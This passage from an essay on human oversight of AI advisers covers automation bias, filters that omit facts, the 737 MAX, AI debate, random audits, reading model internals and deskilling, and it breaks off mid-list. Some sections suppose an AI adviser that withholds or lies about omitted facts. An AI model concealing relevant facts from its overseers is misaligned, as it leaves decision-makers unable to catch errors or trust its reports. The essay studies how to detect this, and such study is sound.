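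The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Half of them had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's advice, which the researchers expected to help. Their accuracy before seeing the advice did not decline significantly, so they could still hear the difference between a normal heart and an abnormal one. In the last block, however, they were right only 52% of the time after seeing the advice, compared with 65% for participants who saw the advice first.

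Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed this. Those who classified the recordings first had become less confident in their initial answers, although these were about as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to question themselves instead of the AI.

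In any single case, that would have been reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI. There are only two possible answers, so whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right.

| Accuracy of the AI | How often they disagree | How often the AI is the one that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 21% | 4% |
| 96% | 22% | 14% |
| 76% | 34% | 56% |
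| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 0% | 80% | 100% |

A physician who believes the 96% figure should side with the AI in any one disagreement, because an AI that accurate would be right in 86% of disagreements. But they should also expect only about two disagreements in ten recordings. An AI that was always wrong would produce about eight, and a 96% accurate AI would produce that many in fewer than one in 5,000 sets of ten. The number of disagreements was therefore the sign of malfunction, which a person can easily miss if they consider each case separately without keeping count.

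The table also shows why errors become harder to catch as AI improves. If this physician disagreed with a 76% accurate system, like the one in the Maryland experiment, the physician would be right slightly more often than the AI. With a 99% accurate system, the physician would be wrong in 96 of every 100 disagreements, and someone who is repeatedly wrong to object will reasonably object less.

The trial has limits. The blocks always came in the same order, and in the last one the researchers paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so the AI's bad advice may not be the only reason for the final drop. Participants also had no patient to examine and no other test results, whereas the call workers in Allegheny County, who were much better at catching errors, had a caller's account and a family's records. But the difficulty is probably not limited to heart sounds, since *Doctors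 vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) also reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers share the work of detecting malfunctions, using software that tracks a system's performance over many patients. One simple way to do this would be to count how often people disagree with the AI. People would have to keep making their own judgements, and record them before seeing the AI's, even if this does not improve the immediate decision.

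### Which extra knowledge helps

To catch a model error, it helps to know how the AI's claim connects to something people can observe without the AI. For example, if the AI claims that bearings are worn, it helps to know that worn bearings should be hot, which can be explained in one sentence. The theory of lubrication is too general to suggest a particular check, and the formula the AI uses to convert vibration into a probability of failure doesn't help if the vibration reading is wrong.

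This suggests a small addition to decision-sufficient explanations. The manager could ask the AI what else should be true if its recommendation is right, and what she would see instead if it were wrong. The AI can tell her which thermometer to check, but it doesn't control the reading, so this is a test it can fail. She would have to read a little more and walk to the pump house.

Such a test still depends partly on the AI's model. If the AI is wrong about how worn bearings behave, the check it suggests may be worthless, and it can't suggest checks for kinds of fault that are missing from its model. Broad understanding helps because it lets a person choose a check that nobody has suggested. The simulator crews did something like this when the procedures no longer covered their situation.

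Premise 2 holds for model errors, since people need something from outside the explanation to notice them, but they may not need much. An experienced pump technician might catch the bad sensor by touching the casing. But in the original story the pump really was worn, so the bearings would have been hot and the AI would have passed the manager's test. The manager would then have had even more reason to trust the AI, even though it had left out the solvent in the river.

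## Noticing that the filter is wrong

A wrong recommendation at least contains a claim that people can test. If the AI reports that the bearings are worn, the manager can walk to the pump house and find them cool. When the AI leaves something out, it implies only that the item doesn't matter, and it implies the same about thousands of other items without naming any of them, so the manager doesn't know which one to check.

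An omission also takes longer to discover through experience than an error does. A mechanic who removes a pump in good condition will probably say so, and the utility can then look for a faulty sensor. If people in the town fall ill, nobody has an obvious reason to go back to a correct report about a pump.

### Four reasons for silence

In the original story, the AI doesn't mention the upstream reading because the reading is irrelevant to the pump decision. This is not a filter error, since the manager asked only about the pump. But the report would have looked the same in three other situations.

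The AI may not know the fact, in which case it can't report it, however honest it is. Perhaps the monitoring station sends its readings to another agency, or perhaps the AI has the reading but doesn't know that the solvent dissolves the new pump's seals.

The AI may also have judged relevance using outdated information. Suppose the utility used to buy pumps with steel seals, and the AI correctly concluded that solvents didn't affect which pump to buy. The utility has since switched to a supplier that uses rubber seals, but nobody has revisited the conclusion. This error is hard to catch because an auditor who looks up the AI's reasons will find ones that were sound at the time.

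Someone may also be holding the fact back. A company that sells pumps and also runs the AI might prefer the manager not to hear about the seals. This would leave the manager as uninformed as a mistake about relevance would. The bank in the example by Martens and colleagues also held back a fact when it hid the effect of an applicant's sex.

If the manager asks whether the AI left out anything that matters to the purchase, the AI will answer "no" every time. That answer is true if the reading is irrelevant, an honest mistake if the AI is ignorant or out of date, and a lie if the AI is withholding something.

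### A filter for the filter

The utility could have a second AI review everything the first one left out. But the manager still has no time to read all of that, so the second AI has to choose what is worth mentioning. When it mentions nothing, the manager faces the same four possibilities again. The same problem would arise with a third AI reviewing the second, and so on.

Extra filters help if they make different mistakes. If each one independently misses 10% of the important items, two together will miss 1% and three will miss 0.1%. But AI systems that learned from similar data may have similar blind spots. If half of the items each filter misses would be missed by every filter of this type, a second filter reduces the share missed only from 10% to about 5.3%, and more filters cannot bring it below 5%.

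A second filter may also be designed around the same question as the first. If it checks whether the pump report was complete, it will correctly approve a report that doesn't mention the river. The regress stops only when people see some material that no filter chose for its relevance.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push its nose up. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea. A similar failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019.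 The two crashes killed 346 people. Most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed until after the first crash.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the pilots came to be uninformed. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. Under a 2011 contract, it would owe Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if they turned out to need it. Boeing could have owed nearly $400 million, counting the planes Southwest had ordered or had an option to buy.

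In 2013, Boeing employees noted that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They planned to use the name MCAS internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), agreed to the plan. Boeing later told the committee that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS, but that account omits the plan to describe the software differently to outsiders.

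At that time, MCAS could activate only at high speeds, in conditions that airline flights don't normally meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the plane handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On the morning of 30 March 2016, the leaders of the 737 MAX programme approved a redesign that let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

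About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. In his email, he assured the official that MCAS "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed.

The committee also found no evidence on whether the pilot knew about it. The two programme leaders believed someone should have told him, but they weren't certain anyone had. In 2022 a federal jury acquitted him of fraud charges. The official would have received the same email whether the pilot didn't know, and was judging relevance by information that had gone out of date that morning, or did know and was holding something back.

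Some people in an organisation can know a fact that never reaches the person who needs it. Others at the FAA may well have known the missing fact. Boeing said that it had told the agency about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had observed the redesigned software during test flights. An international review found that information about MCAS had gone to disconnected groups within the agency, which made its implications hard to recognise.

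Information also got lost inside Boeing. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Six versions of an internal document repeated this finding between 2015 and 2018, but Boeing could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. The chief project engineer, who approved MCAS, told the committee that he had not known about the test. He also hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

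### Was the known procedure enough?

Boeing's defence of the omission resembles the case for decision-sufficient explanations. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that the company did not want to put more in the training manual than was useful to pilots. Pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabilizer, one that moves when it shouldn't. They could flip two switches to cut its electric power, then adjust it by hand. They were supposed to do the same if MCAS went wrong, so knowing the cause would not change what they did.

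Some pilots agreed. In AVweb's *UAL Union*, written after the first crash, Todd Insler, who chaired the pilots' union at United Airlines, said that pilots practised repeatedly for runaway stabilizers. He compared automatic systems to a television, which people can watch without knowing how it works. The unions at Southwest and American Airlines disagreed, as did the national leadership of Insler's own union.

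Insler's argument was reasonable. Like the symptom-based procedures at nuclear plants, it groups faults that require the same response. A flight the day before the Lion Air crash gave it some support. A different crew flew the same plane with the same fault, used the switches and landed safely, although a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit had to tell them what to do. The captain then made a filter error too, reporting several warnings to the maintenance staff without mentioning the switches, so the next crew lacked the most useful piece of information.

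But grouping faults together only helps pilots who can tell that the fault they face belongs to the group. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing tested its assumption about how pilots would respond by moving the stabilizer in a simulator, without simulating a sensor failure that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the bad sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The three crews who faced this all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

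The Ethiopian crew did discuss the switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But MCAS had left the stabilizer in a nose-down position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to fly level. Power to the stabilizer seems to have come back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Telling pilots about MCAS might not have been enough either. The FAA's emergency directive after the first crash didn't name it. The agency's administrator later explained that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, when many of them had asked for information, and the second crash came four months after that. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive should also have required training. Endsley thought its long list of possible symptoms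 did not help pilots recognise this particular failure.

Boeing might have reconsidered its decision to remove MCAS from the manual if it had listed the facts that made MCAS seem irrelevant, such as the high speeds and the 0.6-degree limit. A change to either could then have prompted a review. An AI filter could keep a similar list for everything it omits and recheck an item whenever one of the facts behind its omission changes. This would deal with outdated judgements, but not with facts that the AI never had or that someone is hiding.

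### What a sceptic can infer from silence

Economists have an argument that hiding information shouldn't work for long. Suppose five pump makers each have a certified test showing how long their pump lasts, with results of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Each maker may publish its certificate or say nothing, but can't forge one. Buyers know all this and pay more for a pump they expect to last longer.

If nobody publishes, buyers expect any pump to last 6 years, the average, so the makers of the 8-year and 10-year pumps gain by publishing. The remaining pumps average only 4 years, so the maker of the 6-year pump gains by publishing too. That lowers the average to 3 years, and the maker of the 4-year pump publishes. Only the worst pump is left, and buyers can work out how bad it is from its maker's silence. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) calls this *unravelling* and traces it to 1981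 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Buyers can treat a maker's silence as bad news only because they know the maker has a certificate. An AI adviser that says nothing about the river might have no readings, so a manager who treated every silence as bad news would often be wrong.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* concentrates on another weakness, which arises when the listener has only a few options. In the example, buyers could pay a little more for each extra year. Suppose instead that the price is fixed, and a buyer accepts any pump they expect to last at least 5 years. If every maker stays silent, the buyer expects 6 years and accepts. No maker then gains by publishing, so the buyer also accepts the 2-year and 4-year pumps. An overseer who can only approve or reject is in much the same position. The buyer could solve the problem by refusing any pump without a certificate,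 but would have to know which certificates to ask for.

People are also less sceptical than the argument requires. Farina and Leccese (2025) note in *Hiding a Flaw?* that in earlier experiments with one fact to disclose, senders often withheld bad news and receivers were too optimistic about what they hadn't heard.

Even a perfectly sceptical manager would have trouble with the solvent. If the makers have also tested whether their seals survive it, a buyer who knows about these tests can ask why a maker hasn't published the result, but a buyer who has never thought about solvents won't notice that anything is missing. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2011), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games*, model this with cautious players, who never completely rule out any strategy that the others might still reasonably choose. These players disclose all their information when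 everyone is aware of everything that could matter, as in the standard argument, but may withhold some of it when some players are unaware.

### Rival advisers

A listener who can't notice an omission might hear about it from someone who gains by pointing it out. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. If one leaves out an important fact, the other can win by mentioning it.

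Research on elections gives some support to this idea. *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning* (Schipper and Woo, 2017) models voters who haven't thought about every issue and don't know exactly where the candidates stand. If candidates can send different messages to different voters, the result is the same as if all the voters were aware of every issue and fully informed. This can fail if candidates can't target their messages or if voters lack the ability to reason about politics, but negative campaigning then helps, because candidates have good reason to bring up what their opponents would prefer not to discuss.

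Two AI advisers can expose an omission in this way only if at least one of them knows the missing fact and benefits from revealing it. The judge must also be able to check the fact and see why it matters. Two copies of the same model may both be unaware of the fact, because they probably have the same gaps in their knowledge.

The water example shows that what a debate reveals depends on the question being debated. If the solvent dissolves the new pump's seals, the adviser arguing for the old pump has a reason to say so, and the manager will hear about the leak. In the original story, however, the solvent does equal harm whichever pump the manager chooses. Neither adviser can win the argument by mentioning it, so even a fierce and thorough debate about the pump could leave out the river.

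An experiment with human judges has the same limitation. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. But the researchers supplied each question and its two possible answers, so nobody had to find a missing question.

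The utility could instead reward the second AI for naming anything important to the town that the first one left out. That would give the second AI a reason to mention the leak, but also dozens of trivial things. The utility could take away points for wasting the manager's time, though somebody would then have to decide which things were trivial.

Sometimes nobody who knows what has been overlooked wants to mention it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) gives an example in which someone offers contracts to an agent without having thought of one type of agent they might be dealing with. An agent of another type earns more if that person remains unaware of the overlooked type, and even an agent of the overlooked type may reasonably say nothing.

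Something similar may have happened with the 737 MAX. Boeing described MCAS to Southwest in a 2014 presentation, two years before the redesign. Both companies would save money if pilots didn't need simulator training. Southwest's pilots would have had the strongest reason to object, but they did not hear about MCAS, so they didn't know there was anything to object to.

### Checking omissions at random

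Random checks avoid the regress because people see items chosen at random. The manager could have someone read a random sample of the items the AI left out. The AI can't steer the sample towards harmless items as long as someone else draws it from everything the AI had access to.

Suppose that 1 omitted item in 200 matters. A sample of 300 omitted items then has a 78% chance (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰) of including at least one that matters. But the checker also has to recognise it, and someone who doesn't know what solvents do would see the upstream reading as just another number. If the checker recognises only a fifth of the items that matter, the chance of finding one falls to 26% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰).

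| Share of important items the checker recognises | Chance of finding one in 300 | Sample needed for a 78% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78% | 300 |
| Three-fifths | 59% | About 500 |
| One-fifth | 26% | About 1,500 |

At two minutes per item, 300 items take 10 hours to read and 1,500 take 50. If a utility let its checkers' broad understanding decline, they would therefore have to spend many more hours reading.

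A check that finds nothing can also mislead. If a checker who recognises every important item finds none in a sample of 300 omitted items, the utility can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 100 omitted items matter. If the checker recognises only a fifth of the important items, the true rate could be almost 1 in 20. Few organisations will know how many important items their checker misses. They could find out by planting some in the sample and counting how many the checker catches, although this tests only for problems that somebody has already thought of.

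Sampling is much better at measuring how often a filter goes wrong than at finding one particular mistake. If the solvent reading is one of 10,000 omitted items, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. Sampling works better when mistakes come in groups. If the AI ignores every reading from upstream stations, for example, finding one of them could lead the manager to the rest.

The checker also has to decide when to stop. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, analyses a rule for estimating whether the next sample will be of a kind that nobody has seen before. After *T* samples containing *k* different kinds, the probability is

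(α*k* + θ) / (*T* + θ)

Here θ reflects how strongly the person expected new kinds at the start, and α (at least 0 and below 1) sets how much past surprises raise the expectation of more. With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, a checker who has sorted 300 omitted items into 12 kinds should put the chance that the next item is a new kind at 2.3%. If there were 60 kinds, the chance would be 10.3%, which is a good reason to continue checking.

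The rule helps estimate the probability of something nobody has thought of, which Karni and Vierø's rule left open. However, people have to choose α and θ, and with α = 0 the estimate is 0.3% no matter how many kinds have turned up. The rule also suits samples that are all drawn in the same way, so earlier samples could be a poor guide after an update to the AI. A checker who can't tell a solvent reading from a temperature reading will also count too few kinds and stop too soon.

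### Reading the AI's internal activity

Random checks can't reveal why the AI left something out, but researchers may be able to find out using tools that translate a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while working, into ordinary text. If a translation showed that the AI had connected the solvent with the pump's seals while writing a report that mentioned neither, the manager would have evidence that it was withholding something. A translation might also show that the AI still assumed the seals were steel.

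This evidence is partly independent, because it doesn't depend on what the AI chooses to report. But a translation can be inaccurate, so the manager would still need to check what it seems to show. Translations also can't reveal a fact the AI never had. A heavily used model would produce far more translated text than anyone could read, so someone would still have to choose which parts to show the manager.

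## How the ability is lost over time

The checks described so far work better when the person doing them knows the subject. A manager who trained before the utility had an AI brings that knowledge to the job, but the knowledge may *fade* from lack of use after years of approving short reports. A successor who has only worked with the AI may never *acquire* it. The whole profession may stop *renewing* it, for example if nobody works out how new industrial chemicals behave in rivers.

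The three processes need different remedies. Refresher courses could help a manager who has forgotten something, but a successor who never learned it needs proper training. Neither will help much if the teachers' knowledge is out of date.

### Experienced doctors after three months with AI

In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. It is meant to help doctors find adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The centres switched the system on and off by date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after.

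Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The AI may not have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists other possible causes, including seasonal variation, longer-term trends and changes in the mix of patients. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Busier doctors might well find fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer,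 hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

If the AI was responsible, lack of practice seems an unlikely explanation. Doctors performed 648 unaided examinations in the study's later period, only 18% fewer than before, and three months is a short time to forget a skill learned over decades. A change of habit seems more likely. In a letter to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when the AI was on, and suggest that doctors wait for its marks instead of searching. Doctors could presumably correct that habit faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

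van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, argue that doctors may simply redirect their effort. A doctor who spends less time scanning for polyps can spend more on exposing every part of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the system off.

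Replying alongside van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and two co-authors call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials. They also repeat a warning about existing trials, which compare colonoscopies done with and without AI. If using AI makes doctors worse at unaided examinations, these trials exaggerate its benefit. Across 20 trials, AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In the extreme case where every unaided group's rate had fallen six points, as the Polish rate did, the real benefit would be about two points.

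Finding adenomas is also a narrower ability than the one an overseer needs, because endoscopists know what they are looking for. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose early on while their expertise gradually eroded. This erosion is closer to a loss of broad understanding, but neither study tested whether doctors had stopped raising new questions.

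### Programmers who finish the task without learning from it

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning something new is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign learners to groups. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of tools for making a program do several things at once. All knew the programming language but had never used Trio. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution if they asked.

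Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs most when checking an AI's work. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them this skill.

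Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant, and sorted most of them into six groups.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
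| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked about concepts took only two and a half minutes longer than people who delegated everything, and scored 26 points higher. But the groups were very small, and people chose how to work, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because people spend less time working out what to ask an agent.

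*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at effort. In its experiment, 124 participants had to put six objects in order using clues. Midway through, some could accept a small penalty to learn the correct position of one randomly chosen object. This help was always right and came without any reasoning.

Nobody had help in the first and last parts. Between those parts, participants who never had access to help improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those who could buy it at a high price and 1.32 for those who could buy it cheaply. The evidence for a difference between cheap help and none is weak, since the difference passed only a lenient statistical test. In the last part, all the groups were about equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-help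 group.

Time spent working alone predicted how much people learned, but the number of times they asked for help did not, once the researchers accounted for that time and for initial ability. People who had used the AI also did worse in the last part of the study than their results with it suggested, so an employer who judges staff by their work with AI may overestimate what they could do without it.

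### Directions that are enough for every turn

Satellite navigation gives decision-sufficient explanations to millions of people every day. "Turn left" is all a driver needs at a junction, and a driver who follows every instruction will arrive. Psychologists distinguish knowing the sequence of turns (*route knowledge*) from knowing where places are relative to one another (*survey knowledge*). A driver needs survey knowledge to find another way when a road is closed.

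In *Computer-Assisted Navigation and the Acquisition of Route and Survey Knowledge* (2006), Stefan Münzer, Hubert Zimmer and colleagues compared zoo visitors who followed directions from a handheld device with visitors who used a map. Those who followed directions later remembered the route well but had poor survey knowledge (knowledge of the overall layout). Those who used a map had better survey knowledge and remembered the route almost perfectly.

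For *Wayfinding with a GPS-Based Mobile Navigation System* (2008), Toru Ishikawa and colleagues had 66 people walk six routes. Those using a GPS device walked further and stopped more often than those with paper maps. The GPS users also drew less accurate sketch maps than people who had learned the routes by walking them. The device showed a map on a small screen, so its users could see the wider area but still learned little from the map.

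*Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-Guided Navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 drivers and retested 13 of them three years later. Those who had used GPS more over those years showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. But 13 people are too few to settle whether GPS use caused the decline, and the drivers chose how much to use it.

For most drivers this trade-off is worthwhile, because the directions nearly always work. Drivers also know at once when their phone dies and the directions stop, whereas nothing alerts the manager of the water utility when a pump report leaves out information about the river.

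### How a community's knowledge could collapse

People who learn little at work can still get help from colleagues, textbooks and public forums, if somebody keeps these sources up to date. Questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that programmers may have moved their reasoning to private chats and company documents, where it still exists but outsiders can't learn from it.

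AI may also be changing what people ask their colleagues at work. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, 12 of 13 accounts describe how questions about how to write something or which tool to choose disappear because AI answers them. Juniors still ask senior colleagues about project conventions, business rules and the overall design of a system. These are arguably better questions, so the seniors may be spending their time more usefully. But a junior who no longer asks the basic questions misses whatever else a colleague might have mentioned while answering.

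*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how such changes could reinforce themselves. In the model, a good decision requires *general knowledge*, which a community shares, and *context-specific knowledge* about one person's situation. For the water utility, general knowledge would include how solvents behave in rivers, and context-specific knowledge would include the condition of this pump. The main version of the model assumes that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

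The model measures knowledge by its *precision*, which is higher when people's estimates have smaller errors. *X* is the precision of the community's general knowledge, and *Y* is the precision of one person's context-specific knowledge:

*Y* = 1/σ² + λ<sub>I</sub>*e* + τ

Here 1/σ² is what the person knows without trying, *e* is the effort they put into learning, λ<sub>I</sub> is how much each unit of effort teaches them about their own situation, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. Effort costs *e*<sup>α</sup>/α, where α is greater than 1. People choose the level at which a little more effort would cost as much as it gained them:

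Δ × *G*(*X*) × λ<sub>I</sub> × *g*(*Y*) = *e*<sup>α−1</sup>

*G*(*X*) is the chance that general knowledge is accurate enough to be useful, and Δ is the extra value of getting both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation right. *g*(*Y*) is how much a little more precision improves the chance of judging one's own situation well, and it shrinks as that precision, *Y*, grows. Better AI advice raises *Y*, so people put in less effort. When general knowledge increases, people put in more effort, because knowing their own situation becomes more useful.

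Effort also produces some general knowledge as a by-product. An engineer who diagnoses a strange pump failure fixes the pump and may learn something that helps every other utility. Each person's contribution is too small to benefit them noticeably, so they ignore it when deciding how hard to work. General knowledge in the next period is given by

1/*X*<sub>next</sub> = 1/(*X* + λ<sub>G</sub>*Ie*) + Σ²

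where *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ<sub>G</sub> is how much general knowledge each unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete.

Suppose that Σ² is 0.1, *X* is 5, and people's combined effort adds 5. Then 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, so *X* stays at 5. If AI advice reduces the contribution to 3, *X* falls to about 4.4 in the next period and would eventually settle near 4.2 if the contribution stayed at 3. But effort is less rewarding when there is less general knowledge, so contributions fall again and *X* ends up below 4.2.

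Whether the decline stops depends on the *elasticity* of effort, 1/(α − 1), which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. When *X* is already low, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If *X* then falls to a quarter, maintaining it takes one-sixteenth of the effort. With an elasticity of 2, people still put in a quarter of their former effort, which can be enough for knowledge to recover, but with an elasticity of 6 they put in only one sixty-fourth, and knowledge continues to fall.

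When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate advice reduces general knowledge, but general knowledge doesn't get stuck at zero. When it is above 4, a community that starts with less general knowledge than a certain tipping point eventually loses it all, while one that starts with more keeps a good deal of it. More accurate advice raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every community loses all its general knowledge, however much it starts with. The AI may still describe each person's situation almost perfectly, but nobody has the general knowledge to use the description.

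More accurate advice therefore improves long-run welfare only up to a point. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who adds random noise to the advice. Noise with precision κ reduces the precision of the advice from τ to 1/(1/τ + 1/κ), so if τ and κ are both 4, the result is 2. For communities at risk of collapse, the best policy of this kind may be to withhold the advice completely until general knowledge has recovered, and then permanently limit its precision to the level that is best in the long run. This policy works only if the community still has enough general knowledge to recover without AI.

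### Objections to the model

Everyone in the model is identical and lives for one period. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that this leaves out older specialists, who maintain and pass on knowledge for reasons that AI advice doesn't affect, such as their reputation or the success of their apprentices. Even a few of them would keep some general knowledge flowing, so the community's stock of it could not stay at zero. The model's mathematics supports this. Acemoglu and colleagues show that any steady source of general knowledge that doesn't depend on people's effort prevents a fall to zero, although the community may still settle at a low level.

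The objection is a good one for the next few decades, but later specialists will come from today's newcomers. If those newcomers learn as little as the programmers who delegated everything, fewer of them will become the specialists Robbins is counting on. A model with several generations alive at once could show how long the protection from older specialists lasts.

Kallel and El Louadi emphasise that the collapse happens only if the elasticity of effort is high. Nobody has measured this elasticity, and it probably differs between occupations. Licences, legal liability and professional pride give doctors and engineers reasons to keep learning. People may also redirect the effort that AI saves them towards harder problems, and so add to general knowledge in other ways.

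They also object that the main model assumes that AI contributes nothing to general knowledge, although AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, has already added a great deal to biology. This is a serious weakness, and later advances have made it worse. But a result can be available to everyone before anybody fully understands it, as happened with the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

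The proposed remedy would be hard to apply. No company wants to make its product less accurate, and a country that required it would worry about its rivals. Kallel and El Louadi prefer to improve how people pool and check what they know, which always helps in the model. Regulators in some professions might still manage to limit AI advice.

The model is also limited in what it can show about the worry over decision-sufficient explanations, because the people in it never overlook a question. They know which two quantities to estimate, though they may estimate them badly. A community could have precise answers to all its old questions and still fail to ask a new one.

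### Too little explanation or too little practice?

Most of this evidence compares people who have AI with people who don't. AI gives people a narrow answer and also does work they would otherwise have practised, so the comparison doesn't separate these effects. Similarly, the zoo visitors with maps saw more of the layout than those with directions, but they also had to plan their own way, and either could explain why they learned more.

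Data from ordinary use are of little help because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, they cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them applying skills they already have. Controlled studies can measure whether people acquire new skills, but only on a small scale.

Two experiments with chess players come closer because they compare different kinds of AI help. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* reports that about 300 players sometimes saw the best move at a critical moment and sometimes saw only a warning that the moment was critical. Seeing the best move improved that move more than a warning did, but players then made more mistakes on the moves that followed. After a warning, they played the following moves better. A player who copies a strong move may not know what it was for, much as the manager may approve a new pump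 without knowing what is in the river.

The other experiment lasted 12 weeks and involved more than 200 chess students. According to Poulidis, in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all the students received the same automatic tips, but some could also ask for help that revealed solutions. INSEAD Knowledge explains that researchers chose these students at random and let them ask whenever they liked. Knowledge at Wharton reports that they improved by 30%, and the others by 64%. Everyone had AI, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. But the students who could ask for solutions also had less need to work them out, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of explanation from that of practice either.

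An experiment that did separate them could use a simulated water utility. Every participant would receive equally accurate recommendations from the same AI for several months. Researchers would randomly vary the explanation:

- a decision-sufficient one;
- the same explanation with a few sentences on how the pump, the river and the treatment works affect one another;
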